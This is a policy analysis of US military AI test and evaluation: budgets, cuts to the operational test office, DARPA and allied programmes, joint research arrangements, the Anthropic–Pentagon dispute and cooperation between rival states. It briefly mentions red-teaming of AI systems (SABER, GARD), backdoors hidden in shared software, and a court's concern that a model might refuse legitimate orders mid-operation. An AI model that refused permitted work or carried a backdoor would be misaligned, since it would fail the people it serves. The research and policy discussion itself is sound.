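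The group's request is 25 times the request for basic research, but this ratio doesn't prove that research is underfunded. Drones cost more than experiments, and much of the group's money would not pay for research, though it is in the research budget. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $16.9 billion to buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion to defences against enemy drones, $13.5 billion to logistics and $4.3 billion to personnel, exercises and other support. The department also wants to field many more autonomous systems and spend less on basic research in the same year, which is better evidence of underfunding.

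The remaining $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", the software and interfaces that would let autonomous systems work together. This alone is twice the request for basic research. Developers would test the software on real systems while writing it, and these tests could produce excellent data on machine-to-machine interaction within one force. But a team with a delivery date has good reason to patch a bad interaction without finding out why it happened. If the department set aside 1% of the group's request, or $546 million, it could pay for more than 100 studies at $5 million each.

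The growth in test and evaluation science and technology is the best counter-evidence in the table. At $3.8 billion, this line would be larger than all defence basic research. But it funds the development of new ways to test many kinds of weapon, including hypersonic missiles, and the budget list doesn't separate out AI, so the increase could have a large effect on research on validating AI or almost none.

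The Army's AI budget lines are easier to interpret. In 2026 the Army had $17.0 million for basic research on AI and machine learning, $13.7 million for applied research and $37.5 million for advanced technology. The 2027 request includes no money for any of these lines. The Army may have moved the work elsewhere, since armed services often merge budget lines. But all four of its remaining basic research lines would also shrink, so any AI projects moved into them would have to displace other work.

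Budget titles rarely show whether a project studies people's trust in machines, so *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, CSET, 2020) looked at project descriptions. Only 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy (about 2%) and 11 of 287 related to AI (about 4%) mentioned the word "trust". The count probably misses some relevant work, because a psychologist might write about "reliance" or "workload" instead, and it predates the current models and budgets. Repeating it on the 2027 budget documents with a longer list of words would be an easy way to see whether the share has risen.

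### What DARPA and British programmes fund

DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, has worked on validation for years. Its Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, covered vehicles and aircraft with machine-learning components. Researchers looked for ways to check such a system during design, monitor it in use, and update its assurance case as new evidence arrived. Updating the assurance case resembles the later proposal that test evidence for AI agents should expire.

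In one project in the programme, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues examined an experimental Boeing system that used a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, 2020). They wrote a formal description of possible runway scenes, then had software search a flight simulator for conditions in which the aircraft strayed. In some, it left the runway entirely. They sorted the failures by cause and used them to retrain the network, which removed several kinds of failure and improved the system overall.

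Other engineers can reuse this method, so it is closer to basic research than an ordinary product test is. But it finds failures without showing how rare the remaining ones are. It also worked on a task with a precise measure of success, the distance from the centreline, and engineers can't measure a strike recommendation that way.

DARPA's AI Quantified programme (AIQ) is testing whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system will and won't be able to do. The guarantees are meant to cover whole classes of problem as well as single test items. If the programme succeeds, testers could justify claims about conditions they never tried, which they can't do from the number of trials alone. DARPA presents the idea as a hypothesis, which seems right because nobody knows whether useful guarantees are possible for large models.

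A third, more practical programme is DARPA's SABER, which is meant to build a model "red team" that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems by physical, electronic and cyber means, as an enemy would. It follows an earlier programme, GARD, which produced free software for testing how well models resist deception. SABER should show more clearly how fielded systems fail under attack, but the military has a strong reason to keep the most useful findings secret, so outside researchers may learn little from them.

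DARPA has also studied decisions without an agreed right answer. Its In the Moment programme uses medical triage, where experienced doctors may disagree about whom to treat first, to study whether people are more willing to delegate to an algorithm whose priorities resemble their own. That is useful for human-machine teaming, but willingness to delegate isn't the same as calibrated reliance, because officers may willingly delegate to a system that shares their mistakes.

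These programmes mostly concern validation, with some work on teaming. None focuses mainly on interactions between opposing states' automated systems, which is the area companies have the least incentive to fund.

In Britain, civilian bodies have funded much of the comparable public research. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, put £33 million into a programme on trustworthy autonomous systems from 2020. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, partly inspired by DARPA, announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to combine AI with mathematical proofs of safety. Both programmes address problems that armed forces share, but their researchers have no particular reason to study missile crews or hostile patrol boats. A defence ministry would have to pay for that work separately.

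### The cut to the operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the armed services' tests of new weapons and reports on them to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poor testing. The office wrote the Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational tests of AI.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work the law did not require. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after.

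| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

By January 2026 the office had regained 15 of the 59 civilian posts it lost, but unevenly. Cyber assessment is almost back to its old size, while land warfare has about a quarter of its former posts. The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributed to several factors. Excluding the front office and the unassigned post, each post had about 3.7 programmes before the staff cut, 7.9 immediately after it and 4.7 by January 2026. The average workload is only moderately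 higher than before, mostly because the office oversees fewer programmes.

Averages do not show the loss of expertise. Officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

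Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cut would save $300 million a year. The department said it would give the services "greater trust" and return the office to the oversight role set out in law. The 2027 request for the office is $224 million below its 2026 budget, a reduction equal to about 0.4% of the Autonomous Warfare Group's request for the year.

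Former officials cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) disagree about the cuts to the Pentagon's test office. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, estimates that it lost about 80% of its workforce, including contractors, and predicts that it will fail at its mission. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, says the services need an independent body to keep them honest. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, also values the office but calls it burdensome, and thinks "scaling it back might make some sense" because its scope had grown.

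In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, an unnamed former senior official says a smaller office is unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services carry out the tests themselves and have plenty of test facilities. The official would worry more about a change to testing standards, which the order did not make.

That argument is reasonable for trucks and rifles, which the services have long known how to test, but it is weaker for AI. The National Academies found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard process for testing AI, so the services may have little established practice to fall back on. The standards also need to change, because the 2024 manual excludes generative AI until test methods mature. The cut left the office responsible for the manual with fewer people to develop those methods and write them into the rules.

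The cut may also have reduced research on testing. The office spent much of its money on contracts with IDA, MITRE and universities. IDA and MITRE produced several of the studies of autonomous systems discussed earlier, though not necessarily all under contracts with this office. Zacharias told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office also sought out new testing technology, which the services lack the staff to do. The law may not have required that work by name, so an order to keep only statutory functions put it at particular risk.

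In the 2026 defence policy act, Congress required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but the next request was for a third of the office's 2026 budget. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), members of the armed services committees say that the department has not justified the cuts and has removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. The letter comes from critics of the policy, but the removal matters to researchers whatever its cause, because the reports were one of the few public records of how US weapons performed in tests.

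### New ways to test products

The department is also buying new test capacity. In March 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a system to evaluate AI models as they are released, under a project called Mystic Depot. The defence journalist Michael Peck reported that the system should accept any developer's model without favouring one supplier, audit AI agents, attack models automatically and simulate overloaded or failing networks. It also needs benchmarks that break complicated abilities into smaller tasks that testers can measure.

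Most usefully, the system should compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. The announcement asks whether the team does better than either one alone, a stricter test that people working with AI have, on average, failed in published experiments. If the department makes this comparison with serving officers, it will fill a large gap in the evidence.

Testers can't explain a bad result from the comparison unless they also record how officers respond to each answer. In the earlier radar example, the officer kept 95% of the AI's correct answers and repaired 30% of its errors, and the pair scored 88.5%. With another officer, who kept 98.3% of the correct answers and repaired none of the errors, the pair might get the same score. A commander who sees only that score can't tell whether an officer needs training in leaving good advice alone, like the first, or in spotting bad advice, like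 the second.

Scores on small tasks are easier to interpret, but testers will also need some tests that cover whole missions, with several agents and officers, even though these take longer and are harder to mark.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, unveiled a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. It will supply exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Such data are valuable if developers can't train on them, because a model that has already seen the questions may score well for that reason alone. A good grade would cover only the model, so an armed force would still have to test what its own officers do with it.

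Both projects will mainly help buyers choose between products, which isn't basic research. Suppose testers find that officers catch 30% of one model's errors and 45% of another's. The department can buy the second model, but it has to test again when a new version arrives. Basic research would find out why officers caught a larger share of the second model's errors. The reason might be its screen, the kind of mistakes it makes, or the officers' experience with it. Knowing the reason would also help with future models.

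The same equipment could serve both purposes at little extra cost. If officers completed 2,000 sessions in a year, testers could randomly assign half of the sessions to a screen where officers enter their own judgement before seeing the AI's. With planted errors in every session, testers could probably detect even a modest effect on how many errors officers catch, and do so across many models instead of one. The department would have to plan this before testing began and publish enough of the results for other researchers to use.

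### Rules for buying and using the systems

The government can also create demand for research by refusing to buy systems without evidence. US acquisition rules don't yet consistently require that evidence. Lugo and Davis took two imaginary programmes, one for AI and one for conventional software, through the planning stage of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software. At each step they checked whether official guidance explained what the programme office should do. The guidance worked well for building software in modules and for general cyber security, but it was weak or missing for managing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it and dealing with a decline in performance.

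Much of the missing advice exists in supplementary documents, so this is partly a gap in practice. Lugo and Davis want an AI version of the pathway that puts these controls in the documents every programme must produce. Their study covers the written rules, not real programmes, where experienced staff may do more than the rules require or may ignore them. Better documents also won't help an office set a retraining threshold while nobody knows how much decline is dangerous.

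Some programmes may avoid close scrutiny by taking the alternative "middle tier" pathway, which is for prototypes and weapons that the services want quickly. Staff at the test office told GAO that the services could use this pathway to escape certain tests. According to the August letter, which cites GAO, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026.

The department has recently used its power as a buyer to widen how it may use models. It named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused terms that allowed all lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that Anthropic's terms ruled out uses such as battlefield management and weapons development, and that other large companies had accepted the department's terms. The Cipher Brief cites news reports that the White House later overruled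 the designation for a contract with the National Security Agency. The dispute was about which uses a supplier may forbid, and a contract that permits a use provides no evidence that a model is reliable enough for it.

At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst asked whether the rules were keeping up with the Autonomous Warfare Group. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, that testing be realistic, and that senior officials review certain weapons. Michael said the directive "absolutely needs updating" because of the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. He expected the policy to distinguish between levels of risk and to change more often.

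Michael did not give senators a new text, so his answer could mean stricter rules, looser ones or a mixture. Distinguishing by risk makes sense, since a machine that hunts for mines is less likely to kill civilians than one that selects vehicles in a town. Frequent revision is harder to judge, because it would let officials add new test methods quickly but also let them relax a requirement just because a programme had failed to meet it. Publishing the evidence behind each change would be one protection against that.

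Congress may settle some of this in the 2027 defence policy bill, which sets rules and authorises spending but doesn't provide the money. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on July 22, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had not begun debate by then, because a July 14 vote to start it fell short at 50 to 46. Both chambers must agree on one text before the president can sign it. Neither version includes the $350 billion in mandatory funding.

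Both versions would speed up the use of AI. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reported that the House committee's bill included a framework for deploying new models quickly. The Senate committee's bill calls for a department-wide system for using AI agents and would allow a separate military command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

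The House bill also has the provision most likely to help research, a programme to record and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, from development to operational use. The case for learning by fielding systems depends on somebody counting the errors, and this programme could do that. It would be most useful if staff also recorded near misses and how often each system was used. Without usage counts, analysts could not distinguish ten reported errors in 1,000 uses from ten in a million. Civilian scientists would benefit only if the department released some of the records, perhaps with the names of systems and places removed.

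## What joint research has been proposed, and what has it achieved?

AI companies have the models, armed forces have the crews and combat records, and universities have many of the people who know how to design experiments. American advisers have urged them to work together since at least 2020. Joint programmes have since produced some useful test methods and technical standards, but they have published little about how often military systems fail or how well crews supervise them.

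### Two American proposals

According to CSET, WestExec's 2020 report on testing called on the US Defense Department to fund priority research with industry and universities, set up a body in the defence secretary's office to coordinate AI testing, and write a framework that matches the amount of testing to the risk. CSET hosted the launch but named no sponsor for the report in its announcement. WestExec may have had a commercial interest in faster deployment, because its clients have included defence suppliers such as Boeing.

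In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended a sustained, multidisciplinary initiative on human-AI teaming, run through the national security research laboratories. Researchers would experiment continuously with users, measure how those users perform, and help AI systems take the context of a situation into account. The Commission also wanted NIST, the civilian standards agency, to provide and regularly update measures and tools for evaluating AI.

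| Recommendation | What had followed by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Priority research with industry and universities (WestExec) | DARPA programmes such as AIQ and SABER, then AI Forge in 2026 |
| A coordinating body for AI testing (WestExec) | Partly met: the Chief Digital and AI Office, formed in 2022, offers test tools and advice, but the services still run their own tests |
| A risk-based test framework (WestExec) | A manual in 2024 and guidebooks in 2025, but the manual excludes generative AI |
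| A sustained teaming initiative in the laboratories (Commission) | Separate projects, such as the Air Force's DASH experiments, but no single public programme |
| Measures and tools from NIST (Commission) | A voluntary risk framework in 2023 and an evaluation platform in 2026 |

The recommendations came first, but that doesn't prove they caused any of this. Progress was also slow. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, was still calling for continuous testing and for preparation to test emerging technologies. In December 2025 GAO found that the department needed to update its policies to support its own efforts to modernise testing. The Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026).

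The teaming initiative has achieved the least, probably because it is the hardest to carry out. An office can write a manual with its own staff, but it can study crews for years only if commanders release them from other duties.

### Five ways to organise the work

Forms of joint research differ in who controls the questions and the results. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though individual contracts vary.

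| Form | Who pays | Who sets the questions | Who sees the data | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University grants | Government | Government chooses the theme, researchers design the study | The researchers, and later the public | The researchers, usually without prior approval |
| Defence-affiliated centres | Defence ministry | The office that orders the work | Staff with security clearance | The centre, once the ministry clears the text |
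| Industry consortia | Member companies, sometimes with donors | The members | Mainly the company that owns the data | Whoever the members' agreement allows |
| Shared test facilities | Governments, or users who hire the facility | The user | The user and the facility's staff | The user, within security rules |
| Joint trials by allies | Each government pays its share | The governments together | The participants, who can each hold some back | The governments, if they agree |

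University grants are the most open form of joint research. The Department of Defense's *Gold Standard Science Report* (2025) says that researchers must disclose their results and supporting data in line with public-access rules. The US Army Research Office is giving a team led by the University of Maryland $7.5 million over five years for work meant to guide the next generation of AI systems, Black Engineer reported in 2026. It is too early to expect results. Britain's £33 million programme on trustworthy autonomous systems started earlier and built a network led from the University of Southampton, with separate teams on subjects such as trust, verification and security. It has mainly produced papers and trained researchers, who may never work on a military system.

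Defence-affiliated centres give up some openness for better access. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center is a university partnership led by the Stevens Institute of Technology and sponsored by the Defense Department. Its *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), which the department cleared for publication, covers more than a dozen projects for the Pentagon's operational test office. The projects include a guide to good practice in testing AI and a tool called the Coverage of Data Explorer.

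The tool belongs to a family of methods that check which combinations of conditions appear in a set of data. If a classifier may meet ten conditions, such as snow or darkness, and each is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. The ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of present and absent, which makes 180 in total. One picture covers 45 of these, one for each pair. Testers can therefore cover all 180 with a small number of well-chosen pictures, although they may miss a fault that appears only when snow, darkness and smoke occur together.

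The centre has also worked on combining evidence from different tests. Its *Research Reports* page describes Bayesian methods, which update an estimate as new evidence arrives, for pooling contractors' tests, simulations and the government's own trials. Take the earlier classifier that needs 29,960 trials without an error. If it has already completed m error-free trials elsewhere, and testers count each as worth a fraction w of a new one, then

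new trials needed ≈ 29,960 − w·m

If testers give 20,000 earlier trials a weight of one half, they need about 19,960 new ones. This saving is justified only if the weight is right. If a contractor hid its failed runs, its trials should get a weight of zero, but testers who can't inspect its records may not find out.

Australia gave its Trusted Autonomous Systems centre A$50 million in defence money over seven years to bring companies and universities together. The centre helped write a method for identifying ethical risks in defence AI and a code of practice for uncrewed vessels. Designers can use both, but neither measures how reliably a system works.

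Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium funded by AI companies, in 2023. With several donors, they put more than $10 million into an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers. The fund has supported ways to evaluate models for dangers such as helping with cyber attacks. Research on how military crews work with AI, or how opposing autonomous patrol boats interact, is outside its purpose, as the theory of public goods would suggest.

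Allied governments share the engineers and research ships of NATO's research centre for maritime experiments in La Spezia, Italy, instead of each building their own. Underwater machines from different makers often could not exchange messages because each maker used its own acoustic signals. The centre developed a common signal called JANUS, tested it at sea and published it, and NATO adopted it as a standard in 2017. JANUS helps allies' machines exchange messages, but it does not establish how far an underwater drone should trust the confidence figure in a message from an ally.

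Test facilities are also slow to build. The US National Science Foundation has awarded over $2 million for civilian test beds where researchers could try AI in real settings. These grants are for planning, so experiments are still some way off.

The AUKUS partners (Australia, Britain and the United States) held their first joint trial of AI and autonomy in England in April 2023. Air and ground vehicles worked together to find and track military targets. Britain's defence ministry reported that the partners had exchanged AI models and retrained them during flight. Later that year, the partners exposed robotic vehicles in South Australia to electronic warfare, lasers and attacks on their navigation. Their announcements included no budgets, error rates or measurements of how one country's machines affected another's. The trials are good evidence that allies can share models quickly, but a model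 retrained in flight is no longer the one that testers approved before the mission.

### AI Forge

In the most direct American attempt at joint research, the Defense Department and NSF signed an agreement in 2026 to cooperate on science and technology. Their first shared interests include the $40 million AI Forge, according to a department release republished by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The department also plans to spend $200 million from fiscal year 2028 on programmable cloud laboratories, which researchers can operate remotely.

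NSF makes the public-good argument for AI Forge, saying that many of the AI problems that matter most for national security remain underexplored because they lack immediate commercial uses. To choose the problems, NSF and DARPA brought together leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. This produced 15 research challenges in interpretability, control of AI systems, and robustness against attack. The organisers will revisit the list every six months.

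University teams do the research, and each university may submit one five-page proposal per cycle. A council of government sponsors and others chooses which teams present and which receive money. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives first-cycle limits of $1.5 million and 12 months per project. If every project cost that much, $40 million would pay for 26, or about one for every five of the 129 institutions listed in late August 2026. At that point the page showed no active projects or published outcomes.

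The Maryland grant also works out at $1.5 million a year, but it lasts five times as long. A year is enough to develop a new attack on a model or a way to monitor one, but it is short for a study of trust. Researchers need months to recruit crews and get ethical approval before they can start observing how reliance changes.

Under the rules, teams should release their work under permissive open-source licences, and the research must count as fundamental, which generally keeps it unclassified. The rules also exclude national laboratories and the Pentagon's affiliated research centres, including bodies such as IDA and MITRE, which know the test ranges and can handle secret data. A university team might therefore invent a good method without learning whether it works on a fielded weapon.

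AI Forge doesn't closely match the three gaps either. Control and robustness are closely related to validation, and interpretability could help officers judge an AI system's advice. Interactions between opposing systems are not among the programme's three areas, though individual challenges may involve them.

### Obstacles to joint work

Secrecy affects some findings much more than others. For example, scientists could test whether officers catch more errors if they enter their own judgement before seeing the machine's, and publish the two catch rates and the number of trials without naming the radar, the unit or the targets. In validation, the finding itself is often secret. If testers discover that a classifier fails in snow, that result would be useful to an enemy as well as to scientists. Armed forces should therefore be able to publish more of their teaming research than of their validation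 results, although they could still release the validation methods.

Researchers also need a company's permission to look inside its model, and the company may replace the model before they finish. AI Forge's open licences cover what the universities produce, not commercial models. Researchers could instead study models that anyone can inspect. NSF is contributing $75 million and the chipmaker NVIDIA $77 million to a set of fully open models for science. Other researchers could repeat experiments on these models exactly, but would have to check that the results also hold for the models that armed forces use.

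Some researchers refuse military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, and it let the contract lapse. Yet most of the 160 American AI professionals in a 2020 CSET survey felt neutral or positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI. They were more willing to help with humanitarian tasks than with combat. The response to AI Forge also suggests that researchers object more to particular uses than to defence money in general. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to its first call, and the participants include Berkeley, Harvard and MIT.

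Nationality rules may keep more researchers out of this work than ethical objections do. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead an AI Forge project. Other foreign researchers may take part, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, needs individual approval. Many graduate students in American AI laboratories come from abroad.

Evaluators also tend to depend on the organisations they evaluate. DARPA tells AI companies that AI Forge will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future systems. Companies know the technology, so their advice is valuable, but they have an interest in tests their models can pass. University teams may rely on the same companies for access to models.

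Control over publication can do as much damage as a biased test. If ten teams test a system with a serious fault, and each has a 20% chance of missing it, on average eight will find the fault and two will not. If the sponsor releases only favourable results, readers will see just the two studies that found no serious fault, even though neither team was dishonest. A public register that listed each study before it began would at least show readers that eight were missing. For secret projects, a parliamentary committee or an independent test office could keep the register.

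### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department tested whether a company and an armed force could do joint research on reliability while disagreeing about how the AI should be used. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

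That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company in February 2026 and called its concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would have a veto over the department.

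Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on February 26, 2026, that the company had offered to work directly with the Department of War on making autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the department had not accepted (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The next day he told CBS News that Anthropic had offered to prototype the weapons "in a sandbox", a closed test environment, but that officials were not interested "unless they could do whatever they want right from the beginning" (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

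Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, describes the talks differently. SecurityWeek quoted him as saying that he spent three months presenting scenarios, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile or a drone swarm, and that Anthropic offered an exception for each. He rejected this because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO*, he also said the department had offered to acknowledge in writing the laws and policies that already restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic replied that the accompanying legal language would have let the department ignore those limits. Michael said in March that he needed a "reliable, steady partner" for work on autonomy (Gairola, 2026, *Pentagon Tech Chief Emil Michael Slams Anthropic*).

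Michael's remarks neither confirm nor deny the research offer, so the direct evidence for it is Amodei's word, given during a bitter public argument. Some indirect support comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026), which reports that Anthropic entered a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms during the talks. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* adds that Claude would have turned a commander's spoken orders into instructions for the drones, without choosing targets, and that people could have shut the system down. Anthropic did not win. The bid shows that the company was willing to work on military autonomy within its limits, but it was a contest entry rather than a research partnership.

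In March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. In August the California court found that the department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, the law behind this second designation did not require the company to have a bad motive. The judges found it reasonable to worry that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

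On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the rehearing. On November 20, Michael said in a television interview that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). Until a court rules otherwise, contractors that rely on Claude face legal risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Claude is therefore probably a poor choice for defence-funded research.

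Anthropic feared that Claude would make lethal mistakes, and the department feared that it would refuse a legitimate order. A sandbox study could have begun to measure both risks. By the trial arithmetic given earlier, about 3,000 realistic requests without a refusal would be enough to rule out a refusal rate of one in 1,000, and a stricter limit on lethal mistakes would require more trials. However, no test could have settled who should decide what Claude may be used for.

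Changing supplier also doesn't remove the need to find out how reliable the models are. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's terms, according to SecurityWeek, so the department may now use their models more freely. But in the California case the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

The dispute also illustrates the problem described earlier, that the company understands the model while the armed force holds the records of its use. Two sources told CBS News that US forces used Claude in the attack on Iran. Records of that use could show a great deal about how reliable the model is, but the California court found that Anthropic cannot directly see how the department uses its models. The version for national security users scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

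The case could discourage suppliers from being candid about reliability. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported on an October 20 brief by 17 former officials, including Avril Haines, who had worked on the WestExec report. They warned that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation. The department could reply that it punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, not for a finding about reliability. Suppliers may not feel safe relying on that distinction, because Anthropic gave unreliability as a reason for one of its two refusals.

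A separate research contract might have avoided much of this. It could limit the work to a sandbox, give neither side the right to deploy the result, and name an independent tester and a pass mark before the first trial. The two sides could then begin without agreeing on terms of use. The department's complaint about unpredictable exceptions would still apply to anything it later bought, but the department would at least know what the model could do.

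### Which arrangement suits which gap?

Research on human-machine teaming requires long studies of serving crews, so universities should work with military laboratories and academies. The cadet experiment at West Point is a modest example of this collaboration. The Defense Department has announced a programme called TRIAD that will pair academic teams with the services' laboratories, and it would be a good place for the initiative that the Commission wanted in 2021. The grants should last about five years, as Maryland's does, and include a promise of crews' time, which funding alone doesn't secure. Companies can lend their software and help to run it, but they should not choose which results are published.

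Joint trials by allies are the best option for studying machine-to-machine interaction, short of work with rivals. The AUKUS countries build their systems separately, so a trial can closely resemble a first encounter between unfamiliar systems. A shared facility could hold each country's code in confidence and run the trials.

Testing every pair becomes impractical as the number of designs grows. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n designs, so three AUKUS designs would make three pairs, but 32 designs, one from each NATO member, would make 496. The facility could instead measure how strongly each design responds to a standard set of approaches. This would give 32 response rates, the k values in the earlier patrol-boat example, and engineers could multiply any two to predict whether that pair will escalate. They would then check the predictions on a sample of real pairs. The predictions will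 fail if a design responds differently to different opponents, and these checks could reveal that before a crisis.

Validation work needs to be split in two because many of its results can't be made public, even when the methods can. Universities can develop methods under open grants such as AI Forge's. Defence-affiliated centres with security clearance should then try these methods on real systems and report to a test office independent of the programme being tested. Industry consortia can help with common data formats and lists of known attacks, but their members should not set the pass mark for their own products.

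The two halves of that arrangement are currently disconnected because AI Forge excludes the centres and the department has cut the test office that sponsored their work. An inexpensive fix would be to set aside part of the $40 million for centres to try the best university methods on a fielded system, and to publish how often each method found a fault that earlier tests had missed.

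## Can rival states share safety research?

Encounters between opponents' machines could do the most damage, and allies can't study them by working only with one another. Both rivals would gain from fewer accidents, but neither wants to help the other field better weapons. So far the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Their public announcements mention no joint research.

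### The dilemma

In their 2019 brief, Imbrie and Kania proposed safety measures that the United States could pursue with China and Russia. They acknowledged that although collaboration can make accidents and miscalculation between great powers less likely, it may also make machine learning more reliable, which would let a competitor field AI-enabled weapons sooner and use them more effectively.

Suppose a rival has 100 armed patrol drones, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, so it can expect five accidents in five years. Shared research cuts the chance to 0.2%. If the rival keeps the same fleet, it can expect one accident in five years. If it now trusts the drones enough to buy 200 more, it can expect three. That is still fewer than five, but its opponent faces three times as many drones, each of which works better.

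But if the rival would otherwise have fielded no drones because it didn't trust them, sharing the research would lead to three accidents instead of none. The effect of sharing therefore depends largely on whether unreliability is holding the rival back. Imbrie and Kania thought that bureaucracy and the difficulty of testing might slow military adoption, but they also worried that states would rush unsafe systems into service. They left open how much each country cares about reliability when it fields weapons.

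There is little public evidence on that question. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. A force that values speed so highly may not wait for good test results. If so, sharing safety research would mostly reduce accidents with weapons it would have fielded anyway. But this is a guess about how Chinese commanders would weigh speed against reliability.

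### Four risks of cooperation

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, divide the dangers of cooperation into four:

- The research might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones.
- It might help the rival more than the country that shares it.
- It might reveal secrets about other technology. For example, a joint study of AI-driven cyberattacks could require each side to describe its own networks.
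- It might give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then considered four areas of research and judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification mechanisms and protocols than on shared infrastructure or evaluations.

Bucknall and colleagues use "verification" more broadly than engineers who check a system against its specification. They mean any technical way to confirm a claim about an AI system or the resources behind it, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Confirming that amount doesn't improve the model, and it reveals little to the other side beyond what the company has already claimed. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what its members could learn about one another. Members could fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they had fixed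 in advance.

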